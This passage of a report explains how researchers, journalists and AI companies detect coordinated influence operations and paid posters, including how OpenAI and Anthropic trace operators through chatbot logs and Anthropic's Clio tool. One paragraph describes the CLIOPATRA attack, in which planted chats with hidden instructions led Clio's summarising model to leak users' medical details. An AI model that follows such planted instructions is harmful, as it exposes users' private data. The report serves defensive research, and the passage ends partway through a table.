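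Researchers can also combine several weak signs. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) distinguishes supervised methods, which learn from known campaigns, from unsupervised ones, which need no labelled examples. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) use a statistical model to look for groups of accounts that have similar characteristics and also push similar narratives. They tested it on five Twitter campaigns from three countries, covering four topics. The model's detection power, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, was 1.3 to 4.8 times that of using either account characteristics or narratives alone, and it came close to that of a supervised method. The model also worked when the campaign made up only a tiny share of the accounts on a topic.

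That result is less encouraging for finding paid amplifiers who post from their own accounts. Those accounts were opened in different years, for different reasons, and have little in common. An investigator can't use most of the account characteristics and has to rely on the narratives, which real supporters also share.

### A rare hashtag, before and after it reaches the news

Suppose an investigator follows 1,000 accounts for ten days, and each account independently has a 1% chance of using a certain rare hashtag on any given day. The probability that a particular pair both use it on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. There are 252 ways to pick five days out of ten, so the probability that the pair coincides on five days is about 252 × (1/10,000)⁵, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that match by chance is about one trillionth.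 If the investigator finds such a pair, something other than chance connects the two accounts.

Suppose a news event then makes the hashtag popular, and each account uses it on half the days. Any two accounts now have a 25% chance of both using it on a given day, and a 7.8% chance of doing so on at least five days out of ten. That produces about 39,000 innocent pairs. An investigator who still assumed a rate of 1% would take all of them as proof.

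She can recalculate with the correct rate, but she loses most of the signal. At 50% daily use, about 15 innocent pairs would match on nine or more of the ten days by chance, compared with an expected half a pair on all ten. If she flagged only pairs that match on all ten days, she would miss hired people who skip a day.

A community can cause the same mistake even when there is no news. If 50 of the 1,000 accounts belong to fans of a singer who use the hashtag on half the days, and everyone else uses it on 1% of days, the average rate across all accounts is 3.45%. An investigator who applies that average to every account would expect about 0.0000003 matching pairs, but about 96 pairs of fans will match. Each fan will have links to about four others, and clustering software would pick the fans out as a single group.

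Activists and unions can look more suspicious than fans. A union that asks its members to post a prepared text with a link at the same time will deliberately produce identical wording, a shared link and close timing. The calculation assumes that accounts act independently, which these members don't do. A small probability therefore rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the accounts were paid or share a cause.

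An investigator should compare suspects with people who share their interest, rather than with the platform's average user. Better still, she can look for behaviour that the interest does not explain. For example, a group that takes up a topic two weeks after it was in the news, as happened in Moldova, is more suspicious than one that takes it up the same afternoon.

The order of actions can also help, because it stays the same even if an operator sends the same tasks to another region three days later. If two accounts covered the same ten topics in random order, their full sequences would match about once in 3.6 million cases. News leads people to cover many topics in the same order, so only topics without a news date should count.

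### Which signals survive AI rewording

Coordination detectors are difficult to test because hardly anybody knows which accounts on a real platform are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis got round this by adding invented channels to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels, mainly ones covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, had posted between March and August 2025. They then added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels that pushed fictional claims. An open-weight language model wrote the text. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four campaign posts. The researchers posted none of this on Telegram.

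They varied the wording, timing, links and language, and ran five detectors on each version. The scores below are AUC values, each the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | When it works | When it fails | Effect of AI rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect on copied posts | 0.36–0.53 once each channel has its own version | Destroys it |
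| Shared link | Perfect when posts carry the link | Useless without one | None, but the operator can drop the link |
| Close timing | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts spread over six hours | None, but the operator can stagger posts |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 on reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 on vague claims | Weakens it |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day | Little |

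The detector of similar meaning converts each English or Russian post into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares the lists. It still works when posts are reworded or translated, but the number of campaign posts matters more. At one campaign post a day, the AUC is still respectable, but an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would find, on average, one campaign channel or none. The campaign channels scored higher than most innocent channels, but the innocent channels that most resembled one another scored at least as high.

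The errors also fell unevenly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold so that the detector caught 80% of the campaign channels. It then wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of innocent channels for the loud campaigns, but 16.6% for the hardest quiet one. In that campaign, the false-positive rate was about 30% for alternative-geopolitics channels and for aggregators of open-source intelligence, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. The detector that looks for similar wording, however, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war in June. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still plausible, because whole political communities relay the same news agencies, which makes their channels look coordinated.

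The Moldovan network would probably have counted as loud by this measure, because the score depends on the share of posts that follow orders. Members had to publish four or five political posts a week, fewer than in the quietest simulated campaign, but were only required to add one post about a hobby. About four posts in five therefore followed orders, compared with one in eleven in the quiet simulation. Detection would have been harder because much of the content was video, which software must transcribe first, and because the curators spread each task over days, while the detector only compares posts made within six hours of each other. Widening that window would catch more of the network but also more coincidences.

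A further experiment suggests that this signal may weaken. Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns in a simulated Telegram where the same model also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. The detector, which looks for posts with similar meaning, fell to an AUC of about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in this version, which explains part of the fall. One model writing everything is an extreme case, but real platforms move some way towards it when people ask AI to polish their posts.

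Some ordinary channels in the simulation read the campaign's posts and restated its claims in their own words, and content alone can't distinguish these channels from paid ones. In each run of one campaign, the detector flagged about 65 innocent channels, including 11 that the campaign had persuaded.

### Looking at what accounts do

Two other studies from 2026 ignore what posts say and describe each account by its actions. Ariyarathne and colleagues write an account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. A second string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags or images. They split the strings into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, measure how much each session differs from the one before, and summarise the differences in twenty numbers. Genuine users' behaviour tends to change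 moderately between sessions, while bots' behaviour either hardly changes or changes abruptly. Members of one campaign change in similar ways.

They tested the method on 32 influence campaigns disclosed by Twitter, with control accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. Its mean F1 was 0.88, while three older methods scored 0.76 (shared timing), 0.56 (shared hashtags) and 0.53 (shared reposts). Results for single campaigns ranged from 0.71 for one from Qatar to 1.00 for two others. On a botnet that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams, the new method scored 0.94, below the 0.99 of both shared reposts and shared timing. Those bots amplified one another so openly that the simpler methods were enough. As a plain bot detector, the new method scored 0.86, below Botometer's 0.92, but it used 20 features instead of more than 1,000.

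The 0.88 comes from easier conditions than an investigator faces. Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, whereas on a platform almost none do. The classifier also learned from other members of the same campaign, which somebody must already have found. The older methods need no such examples, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. One of them, the hashtag method, scored an F1 of 0.66 or 0.67 in 12 of the 32 campaigns. A detector that flags every account in these tests would get 0.67, so the method may not have distinguished campaign accounts from others in those 12.

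Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, used data on 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018. Of these accounts, 99 belonged to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm, so the people running them were certainly paid. For each user they estimated a behavioural policy, a table of how likely the user is to start a thread, comment, reply or wait, given what has just happened. A classifier then compared the tables without using the text of the posts or comments.

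The best version reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for trolls and ordinary users) of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that read the text. After only three actions, the scores were 91.4% and 74.2% respectively. New users tend to begin by replying to others, whereas the trolls often opened several threads in quick succession. For 50 of the 99 trolls, about 85% of their actions were creating threads. The trolls also posted again within a minute about twice as often as ordinary users (25.2% against 12.8%) and were more likely to go silent for over three days.

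Hired people can leave traces in their behaviour, at least when their job is to start threads all morning. A paid amplifier who mixes a few paid posts into her ordinary use gives the classifier much less evidence. The study's closest test used simulated accounts that behaved normally at first and then like trolls. When a tenth of the history was normal, the behaviour classifier scored 90.1% and the text classifier 88.1%. When half was normal, they scored 86.1% and 86.6%, and the behaviour classifier had become less consistent. A person who alternates between her own posts and paid ones would be harder still to detect, because her history has no clean break.

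The classifier was trained on accounts that Reddit had identified as trolls by its own methods, so it learned to recognise the kind of troll that Reddit could already find. Reddit listed 944 accounts, but 797 had no activity left to study and others had too little, which left 99. The classifier consistently labelled three of these as ordinary users. For one of the three, 77.5% of its actions were replies to people. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Reddit may have had other evidence, such as IP addresses, or that these were the trolls' personal accounts, or that Reddit had made a mistake.

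A high score can also mislead. The 94.9% is an average over two groups, and since classifiers get nearly all the ordinary users right, it implies an F1 of about 90% on the trolls. For example, a classifier could reach that by finding 89 of the 99 trolls and wrongly flagging 10 of the 11,965 ordinary users, a false-positive rate below 0.1%. On a platform with a million ordinary users and 100 hired ones, the same rates would wrongly flag about 840 people and correctly flag about 90. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending doubtful cases to an analyst instead of removing accounts automatically.

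Platforms can also link accounts by device and network address, which outsiders can't see. This helps when one person runs three accounts from the same phone, as the Moldovan recruits might have done, but not when 200 people each use their own phone.

### Why detectors of AI-written text are weak on posts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe detectors of machine-made text as having limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. These detectors measure how closely the words follow patterns typical of a language model. DetectGPT, for example, makes many small changes to a text and checks how far its probability under a model falls, since the drop tends to be larger for machine text.

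Short posts are harder to classify than essays largely because they contain less evidence. If words contribute independently, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random noise grows with the square root of that number. Suppose a detector separates human from machine essays of 500 words by four standard deviations, which is excellent. It will separate posts of 20 words by only 4 × √(20/500), or 0.8 standard deviations. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it will catch about 95% of the machine-written essays but only about 6% of the machine-written posts.

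Pooling an account's posts makes bots easier to detect. Fifty posts of 20 words make 1,000 words, and the separation rises to about 5.7. But if a paid person uses the model for only one post in five, the separation falls back to about 1.1. They may also edit the model's text. Vassar and colleagues note that many campaigns now have people select, edit and publish what AI generates, and the Moldovan recruits were advised to do this.

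A detector can do much better under favourable conditions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a simple classifier on letter patterns to separate their model's posts from real posts by the same channels, and it reached an AUC of 0.96. It was trained on plenty of labelled text from that model, whereas an investigator usually knows neither the model nor the prompt. The same kind of classifier also separated older real posts from newer ones with an AUC of 0.66, so part of the score came from changes of subject over time.

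Human readers may not catch what other detection methods miss. Vassar and colleagues ran a four-week contest in which 108 student teams built bots to sway a simulated election. Afterwards, students reported no more confidence in spotting bots than before. However, only 83 answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first, and the survey measured confidence rather than skill.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not identify paid posters, since many honest people use chatbots to tidy or translate their posts. An AI company that can match a post to its own logs or watermark knows more, because it can see which account requested the text.

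### What 17.5 million news comments showed

Journalists carried out the largest recent search of this kind. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, published in July 2026, covers at least 17.5 million comments under European public broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook posts from April 2025 to March 2026. Teams at the broadcasters looked for repeated text, shared hashtags and comments posted close together in time. They found more coordinated inauthentic activity about Iran than about any other subject.

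Some cases were easy to detect. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence, calling for harsh punishment of Iranian demonstrators, under a post by the German news programme Tagesschau. More than 190 of these comments arrived within one minute. On 2 March, identical calls for violent revenge made up 153 of the 414 comments under a post by another German programme, ZDFheute. Many of the accounts in the January case were new, had hardly posted before and appeared to be in India, which suggested a commercial engagement farm. IIBSA, an institute for research on antisemitism, helped to analyse 4.2 million Tagesschau comments. Its report, *Influence Campaign and Bot Networks in Support of the Iranian Regime*, also lists long strings of digits in the account names and very few followers. A bot detector and a coordination detector would both flag accounts like these.

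The largest coordinated group was on the other side and was much harder to judge. It supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, and posted tens of thousands of comments. Near-identical text appeared hundreds of times under the posts of six broadcasters. Several newsrooms found the same misspelled hashtag, #DigitalBlackoutlran, with a small L in place of the capital I in "Iran". Hashtag errors helped expose paid posting in Moldova, but here most of the newsrooms concluded that the accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora, who had likely copied the text from messaging channels. A shared mistake proves that people copied from a common source, but that source may be an employer or a group chat.

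The Tagesschau team also saw what looked like automated posts alongside the genuine campaign, published minutes apart and nearly all containing "King Reza Pahlavi". Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation researcher at the University of Toronto, told the Austrian broadcaster ORF that real people largely lead the movement. He distinguished them from obvious bots and from a "gray area" of probably real accounts that coordinate closely across platforms. Any paid participants would be in that gray area, and comment data cannot identify them. IIBSA likewise warns that coordinated activity does not always mean a bot network.

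The journalists could show that accounts had acted together, and often that software was involved, but not who was behind the messages about Iran. They came a little closer with a campaign about the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand. About 100 of its accounts had opened on the same day, and many followed a page affiliated with Cambodia's ruling party, but the journalists established no direct link. The data may understate parts of the problem because some broadcasters' filters had blocked abusive comments before the count. The article gives no false-positive rate, which matters less for 190 identical comments in a minute than for activity involving the diaspora.

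The most useful lead on a supplier came from following accounts by hand. ORF had found more than 180 bots whose comments shifted over several weeks from criticism of Israel to illegal antisemitic abuse. Its reporters checked where else those bots commented and reached an influencer, who told them about buying comments for his or her own profile from a Turkish agency. It is still unknown who ordered the antisemitic comments.

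## Finding the operators among an AI company's users

The journalists who searched the broadcasters' comments rarely learned who was behind them. But an AI company's investigators can read customers' requests, which often include details that the finished posts leave out, such as the intended audience or a manager's complaints.

Investigators usually start with a lead, which takes them to a first account. They then look for linked accounts, search online for the accounts' outputs, attribute the operation, ban the accounts and report their findings. Before the ban, an innocent customer can look much like an operator.

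### Leads from inside and outside

Most internal leads start with software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) mentions classifiers that check users' requests for harmful content and check Claude's replies before or after delivery. Leads may also come from a platform, a journalist or a rival AI company. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own monitoring and investigations, and the other two through tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed it to the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI about an operator who kept returning to ChatGPT led it to a Claude user mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

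The "No Bell" case began with a tip from Meta, which OpenAI followed to one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles and social media posts about African politics. Meta removed Facebook Pages that had published some of the text while posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The user mostly wrote prompts in English for English-speaking readers, so a search for customers who write in one language for readers of another might have missed the account. But the user occasionally pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian and attributed them to a manager. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

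The byline ruled out the explanation that the user was a freelance writer pasting in feedback from a Russian editor. Many of the articles ran on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

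Tips can be mistaken, and some are malicious. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described filing thousands of false reports to get a dissident's X account restricted. An AI company that banned customers on tips alone would be easy to manipulate in the same way, so a tip justifies only looking into an account.

### Searching across conversations

Classifiers mostly judge conversations one at a time, and a single request for a political comment is seldom suspicious. Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the method in *Clio* (2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups the summaries by meaning, much as the detector tested on Telegram did with posts. A model then writes a title and description for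 each group, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

When Anthropic looks for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. In one such search, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts, all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Because Clio compares meaning, it also grouped requests worded too differently for a search for identical text to catch.

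Grouping similar requests is probably the best published method an AI company can use to notice paid amplifiers. If 200 recruits like those in Moldova pasted the same task into Claude on the same evening and asked for a personal version, their requests might form a group, though 200 could be too few to stand out among millions. A union's letter-writing campaign would form the same kind of group, so someone would still have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

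Anthropic does not ban accounts because of a Clio group alone. Using Clio, it found that its classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its rules forbid this even when done openly, so a ban over election content is weak evidence of a covert operation.

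In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked the privacy protections in a local copy of Clio's research version. They added chats written to land in the same group as a target's medical conversation, with hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal what the target had said. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Safety searches omit two of the protective layers by design, so users' privacy there depends mainly on who may open the results. As the attack shows, text in a chat can steer the model that summarises it, so investigators have another reason to read the original before they act.

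### What the first account gives away

Once investigators have an account to examine, they look for signs that the customer is producing opinions to order that will be presented as other people's. Five such signs recur in the published cases, and each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal in the prompts | Who else does this | What makes the innocent explanation unlikely |
|---|---|---|
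| Many short comments in different voices from one prompt | A marketing agency drafting advertisements, or a novelist | The comments appear online under separate names, as if from strangers |
| Prompts in one language for readers of another | A translator, an exporter or a migrant | The text claims a local identity that the writer doesn't have |
| Instructions to hide where the writer comes from | A non-native speaker who wants to sound fluent | The customer names the nationality to conceal |
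| Posting quotas | A social media manager with a content calendar | The quota applies to each of several fake accounts |
| Progress reports for a superior | Any agency with a client | The report covers keeping fake accounts alive or avoiding detection |

The Kenyan case shows that the form of a request proves little. The user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Those tweets were also meant to look spontaneous, and Anthropic could tell them from the political ones only by reading the content.

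Language alone is weaker evidence still. The Chinese critics of American data centres wrote prompts in one language for readers of another, but so do millions of honest people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also describes a second group of Chinese accounts, whose users asked for cartoons about trade that showed Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. That request is stronger evidence than language because a translator would have no reason to leave Xi out.

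Many people ask a chatbot to make their English sound native or less like a chatbot's, so the "No Bell" user's request to write like a human journalist proves little by itself. The operators who promoted the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, which is much harder to explain as a wish for good grammar.

### Quotas and reports as evidence of hired staff

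Posting quotas and progress reports matter most in a hybrid operation because they reveal a working relationship. A programmer can set a script to post 20 times a day, but has no reason to ask it for daily updates or advise it on making an account look convincing. When a customer pastes in such instructions, they were probably written for at least one hired person.

Operators' reports to their superiors can be very detailed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) exposed a Chinese operation nicknamed "Sneer Review", in which a user had ChatGPT write what looked like a performance review. It listed timelines, target platforms and maintenance tasks, beginning with logging in to each account to check that it still worked. The accounts that OpenAI found online behaved much as the review described, which corroborates it. The status reports of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement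 put the number of operators in one province at 300. They also claimed that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support. If so, the operation sought help from people outside its staff, but OpenAI could not identify any of these influencers.

Private messages can also be a sign of hired people. Users in Russia who ran a German-language operation called "Helgoland Bite" asked ChatGPT to translate what read like short chat messages from Russian into German. Some discussed when to post, and others mentioned payments. This looks like somebody in Russia managing a German speaker, although OpenAI did not identify the recipients. A small importer would send similar messages to a German advertising partner. The payments matter here because the same users also generated political posts that appeared on a Telegram channel posing as independent German news.

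Recruitment messages are harder to judge. In an operation that OpenAI linked to China and called "Silver Lining Playbook", users asked OpenAI's model to draft emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. The drafts flattered the recipient, promised bonuses, gave few details about the work and quickly moved the conversation to a video call. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment. It suggested checking whether an offer names a real role, a verifiable employer and plausible pay.

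All this evidence fits staff who run fake personas better than people who sell posts from their own accounts. A recruit like those in Moldova receives the quota on Telegram and doesn't need to show it to a chatbot. An AI company would be more likely to catch the curator who writes the tasks, if the curator uses its model.

### Firms that work for several clients

A commercial firm's staff use the same accounts for influence work and ordinary business, so its records mix the two. In the case Anthropic published in April 2025, a commercial operator with several clients, none in the United States, ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with an invented personality and fixed political views. The operator used Claude to write replies in the right language for each persona, draft prompts for image generators and judge the resulting pictures. Claude also decided whether a persona should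 like, share, comment on or ignore each post by a real user.

Investigators have less to search for when operators ask a model whether an account should like a post than when they ask it for text, because a like has no wording to match to a log entry. If the platform cooperates, investigators can compare the sequence of decisions in the logs with what the accounts did. Brands' customer service tools also select which posts to answer, so invented personalities with assigned politics are stronger evidence of an influence operation.

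The accounts count as bots, since a model made the decisions that a hired person would otherwise have made. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral. The operator preferred moderate views and long, steady engagement. Anthropic thought the content was consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm a state link. Its investigators used Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, which summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic did not say which of these produced the first lead.

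"High Five", an operation in OpenAI's June 2025 report, seems at first more likely to have used paid human posters. OpenAI connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Users pasted in social media posts about politics, especially about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, and had ChatGPT suggest themes for replies. They then requested large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no longer than ten words, in English or Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). They also used the model to write statistics and sales pitches about the campaign. In the pitches, they claimed five TikTok channels. OpenAI found all five, which posted the same videos with different captions.

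Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under those videos. They had no videos of their own, followed nobody and typically had between 0 and 10 followers. The Facebook accounts, which commented under mainstream news reports, typically had no friends, and their first profile pictures dated from mid-December 2024. These are fake accounts, and there is no sign that Filipinos were selling posts from their own profiles. OpenAI did not say whether employees pasted the comments in by hand or software posted them, so the fact that a company ran the operation is not enough to classify it under "paid amplifiers".

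The same users also produced ordinary marketing material, which supports the view that a PR firm was serving several clients. Banning them therefore cuts off some lawful work.

### From one account to a network

Investigators link accounts through shared technical details, prompts or destinations for the text. Technical details can connect unrelated people and fail to connect accounts in the same operation. Employees in one office share a network address, and so do strangers who use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Even the prompts in a single account may come from people who have never met, since Anthropic once used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. The operation that Anthropic tied to the exiled Iranian opposition had no shared account infrastructure, but investigators linked its workspaces through a common playbook they found in each one.

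OpenAI located parts of "Trolling Stone", the campaign to defend the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who belonged to a for-hire operation, wrote in English and the others mostly in Russian, but they all produced material in Argentinian Spanish.

Some of the tasks were to write short articles on general Argentinian news, which appeared on six Facebook Pages posing as local outlets. All six Pages opened on 14 or 15 October 2025. Facebook showed the managers' locations for four of them, and these were Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, the same three countries OpenAI had identified from its own data. The two companies' records were independent, so the match is good evidence of a single team.

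Other users translated articles about Rudnev from Russian, and further accounts generated comments on those articles, so the operation was mostly commenting on its own material. Its main outside target was the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Accounts complained about the magazine's journalism under its posts about music, where one reader replied "eh????". Some comments pointed to an article that supposedly refuted the magazine. The byline named an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user had edited the article the day before publication.

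The instructions OpenAI saw are evidence that the users were following orders rather than defending Rudnev out of sincere belief, although he presumably has sincere followers in several countries, some of whom might ask a chatbot for help. The Pakistani user had received an order for 20 posts a day. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a second set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the Pakistani user. These covered the expected number of posts and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. OpenAI therefore saw someone preparing orders in Russian and someone trying to carry them out in Pakistan, but it did not see who paid.

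### Matching outputs to published posts

To find out where a text was posted, investigators search the internet for the model's exact words. An exact match is strong evidence if the sentence is long and unusual, but almost worthless if it is a common phrase such as "Great work, Mr President!"

Several matches between a user's generated comments and online posts are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose each generic comment has a 5% chance of appearing online by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, the probability that at least six of seven comments from the same prompt appear is about one in ten million. OpenAI found six of seven when it searched for the Rybar user's tweets. Comparing the number of comments generated and posted can also help. In "Sneer Review", ChatGPT had produced 220 comments about a Pakistani activist, and the TikTok video attacking her showed 199, which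 suggested that the operation had written most of the visible discussion.

A match between text in a user's ChatGPT account and a post online does not show which came first. Somebody may have pasted a published post into ChatGPT for translation, so investigators need to know that the model wrote the text before anyone published it. They knew the order for the article against Rolling Stone because the user edited it on 26 October and it appeared on 27 October.

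Light editing does little to stop an AI company from matching a published article to text its model generated. In "Trolling Stone", somebody removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT from an otherwise nearly identical article. In "No Bell", a Ghanaian website published an article without its dashes, which left one sentence garbled. A program that ignores punctuation would match both articles to the generated text.

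Changing words hampers matching more, especially in short texts. Suppose a program looks for runs of five consecutive words that two texts share. A comment of 20 words contains 16 such runs, and changing every fifth word breaks all of them with only four changes. An article of 600 words contains 596 runs. An editor who changes one word in 25 makes 24 changes, which break at most 120 runs and leave about 80% intact. Matching therefore works much better on articles than on comments, and a paid amplifier who rewords a supplied comment may defeat it in under a minute. Investigators can compare meanings instead, but that method produced false positives on Telegram.

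Some operators unintentionally make their content harder to match to a model's output by passing the text through other tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian marketing company that used ChatGPT to write video scripts and translate them into French, then used other companies' models to make the videos. A caption on one video had "ces" where ChatGPT had correctly written "ses". The two words sound alike, so OpenAI concluded that somebody had probably transcribed the caption from the audio. To match a video like this, an investigator has to transcribe it first and allow for such errors.

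Even when the model did not write the posts, investigators can compare what the customer entered with what appears online. The status report on the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, named a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October 2025, alongside memes on the themes listed in the report. Most of the accounts had opened at about the same time. The memes had not been made with ChatGPT, so a search for text matching its output would not have found them.

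### From social media posts to a fake think tank

The International Burke Institute case, which OpenAI published in August 2026, shows that a few promotional posts can be part of a much larger operation. The investigation started with AI-generated comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Users in Russia had written the prompts in Russian, mostly asking for comments in English. Some comments were replies asking real Substack authors to follow the institute.

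The posts led to the institute's website, which was registered in February 2025. It gave an address in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. ChatGPT had not written its articles, so OpenAI had no logs to compare them with and had to check them by hand. It found that 34 of 36 articles the site linked to its experts were copies of work published elsewhere. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. A detector of AI-written text would not have flagged these articles, since real scholars had written them.

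The website also published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, along with polemical reports on France, Germany, the EU and the United States. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light". An English or German author would be unlikely to use the Russian word, but machine translation from Russian or a related language could leave it untranslated.

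The stolen articles and the order to hide the Russian traces are stronger evidence of an influence operation than the Russian prompts and clumsy translations, which could also come from a small institute with a Russian-speaking publicist. One of the operators also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. OpenAI did not say who read the summaries, but they would suit a supervisor who knew no German or French.

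A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the users in Russia. They may have worked for the operation without knowing it, or they may have hired the Russians. The connection can't be determined from ChatGPT logs alone, and the obvious next step would be to ask the people in Israel.

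### Attribution, the ban and the report

Attribution gets harder at each level, from the country to the organisation and then to the client. Investigators have to infer even the country, because OpenAI and Anthropic both block access from some of the places where operators work, and operators there connect through VPNs. The evidence is the language of the prompts, working hours and small mistakes. The "Silver Lining Playbook" users claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong but wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Russian is weaker evidence of location, since people speak it from Israel to Kazakhstan.

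Users sometimes tell the model who employs them. A "Sneer Review" user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, and OpenAI reported the claim but said it had no independent evidence for it. Contractors exaggerate, and anyone can lie about their employer. In the cases that Anthropic tied to three Iranian state institutions, users also named their employers, but investigators could compare the chats with branded document footers and public information about the individuals.

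Similar content is not enough to connect two operations, since anyone can copy an image. An account in the trade campaign had posted images of President Marcos that also appeared on accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI said this was insufficient to establish a connection.

A company needs less proof to ban a customer than to attribute an operation. It only has to show that the customer broke its rules, which it can do without knowing who the customer is. But once it bans the operators, its investigators can no longer watch them work. After OpenAI banned the "High Five" accounts, the same people apparently tried several times to return, and OpenAI recognised them by technical details and behaviour.

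When an AI company publishes its findings, outsiders can add evidence it could not see and correct its conclusions. Anthropic listed domains and accounts from the French advertising agency's network, along with a server identifier that tied about 70 fake news sites to one customer. In 2024 OpenAI rated the "Stop News" operation 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have become its partners. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably invented and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert material into the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating to 2.

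## Telling a covert operation from lawful paid promotion

Posting quotas, supplied themes and payments show that people were hired to post, but paid political work is often lawful. During the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, candidates and outside groups paid both online celebrities and unknown people to post, often with no on-screen mention of the payment. An American marketing agency's files could contain much of what reporters found on the Moldovan curators' Telegram channels.

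### Five separate questions

Five questions help to separate the cases, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | What a "yes" looks like | Where the answer usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hide the payment? | Viewers see a personal opinion and no mention of money | Campaign filings, messages to recruits, the recruits themselves |
| Does anyone hide the sponsor? | The client stays behind an agency or a front group | Contracts and payment chains |
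| Does the sponsor dictate the message? | A script, approval before publication, or a ban on certain subjects | Briefs and contracts; matching wording is weaker evidence |
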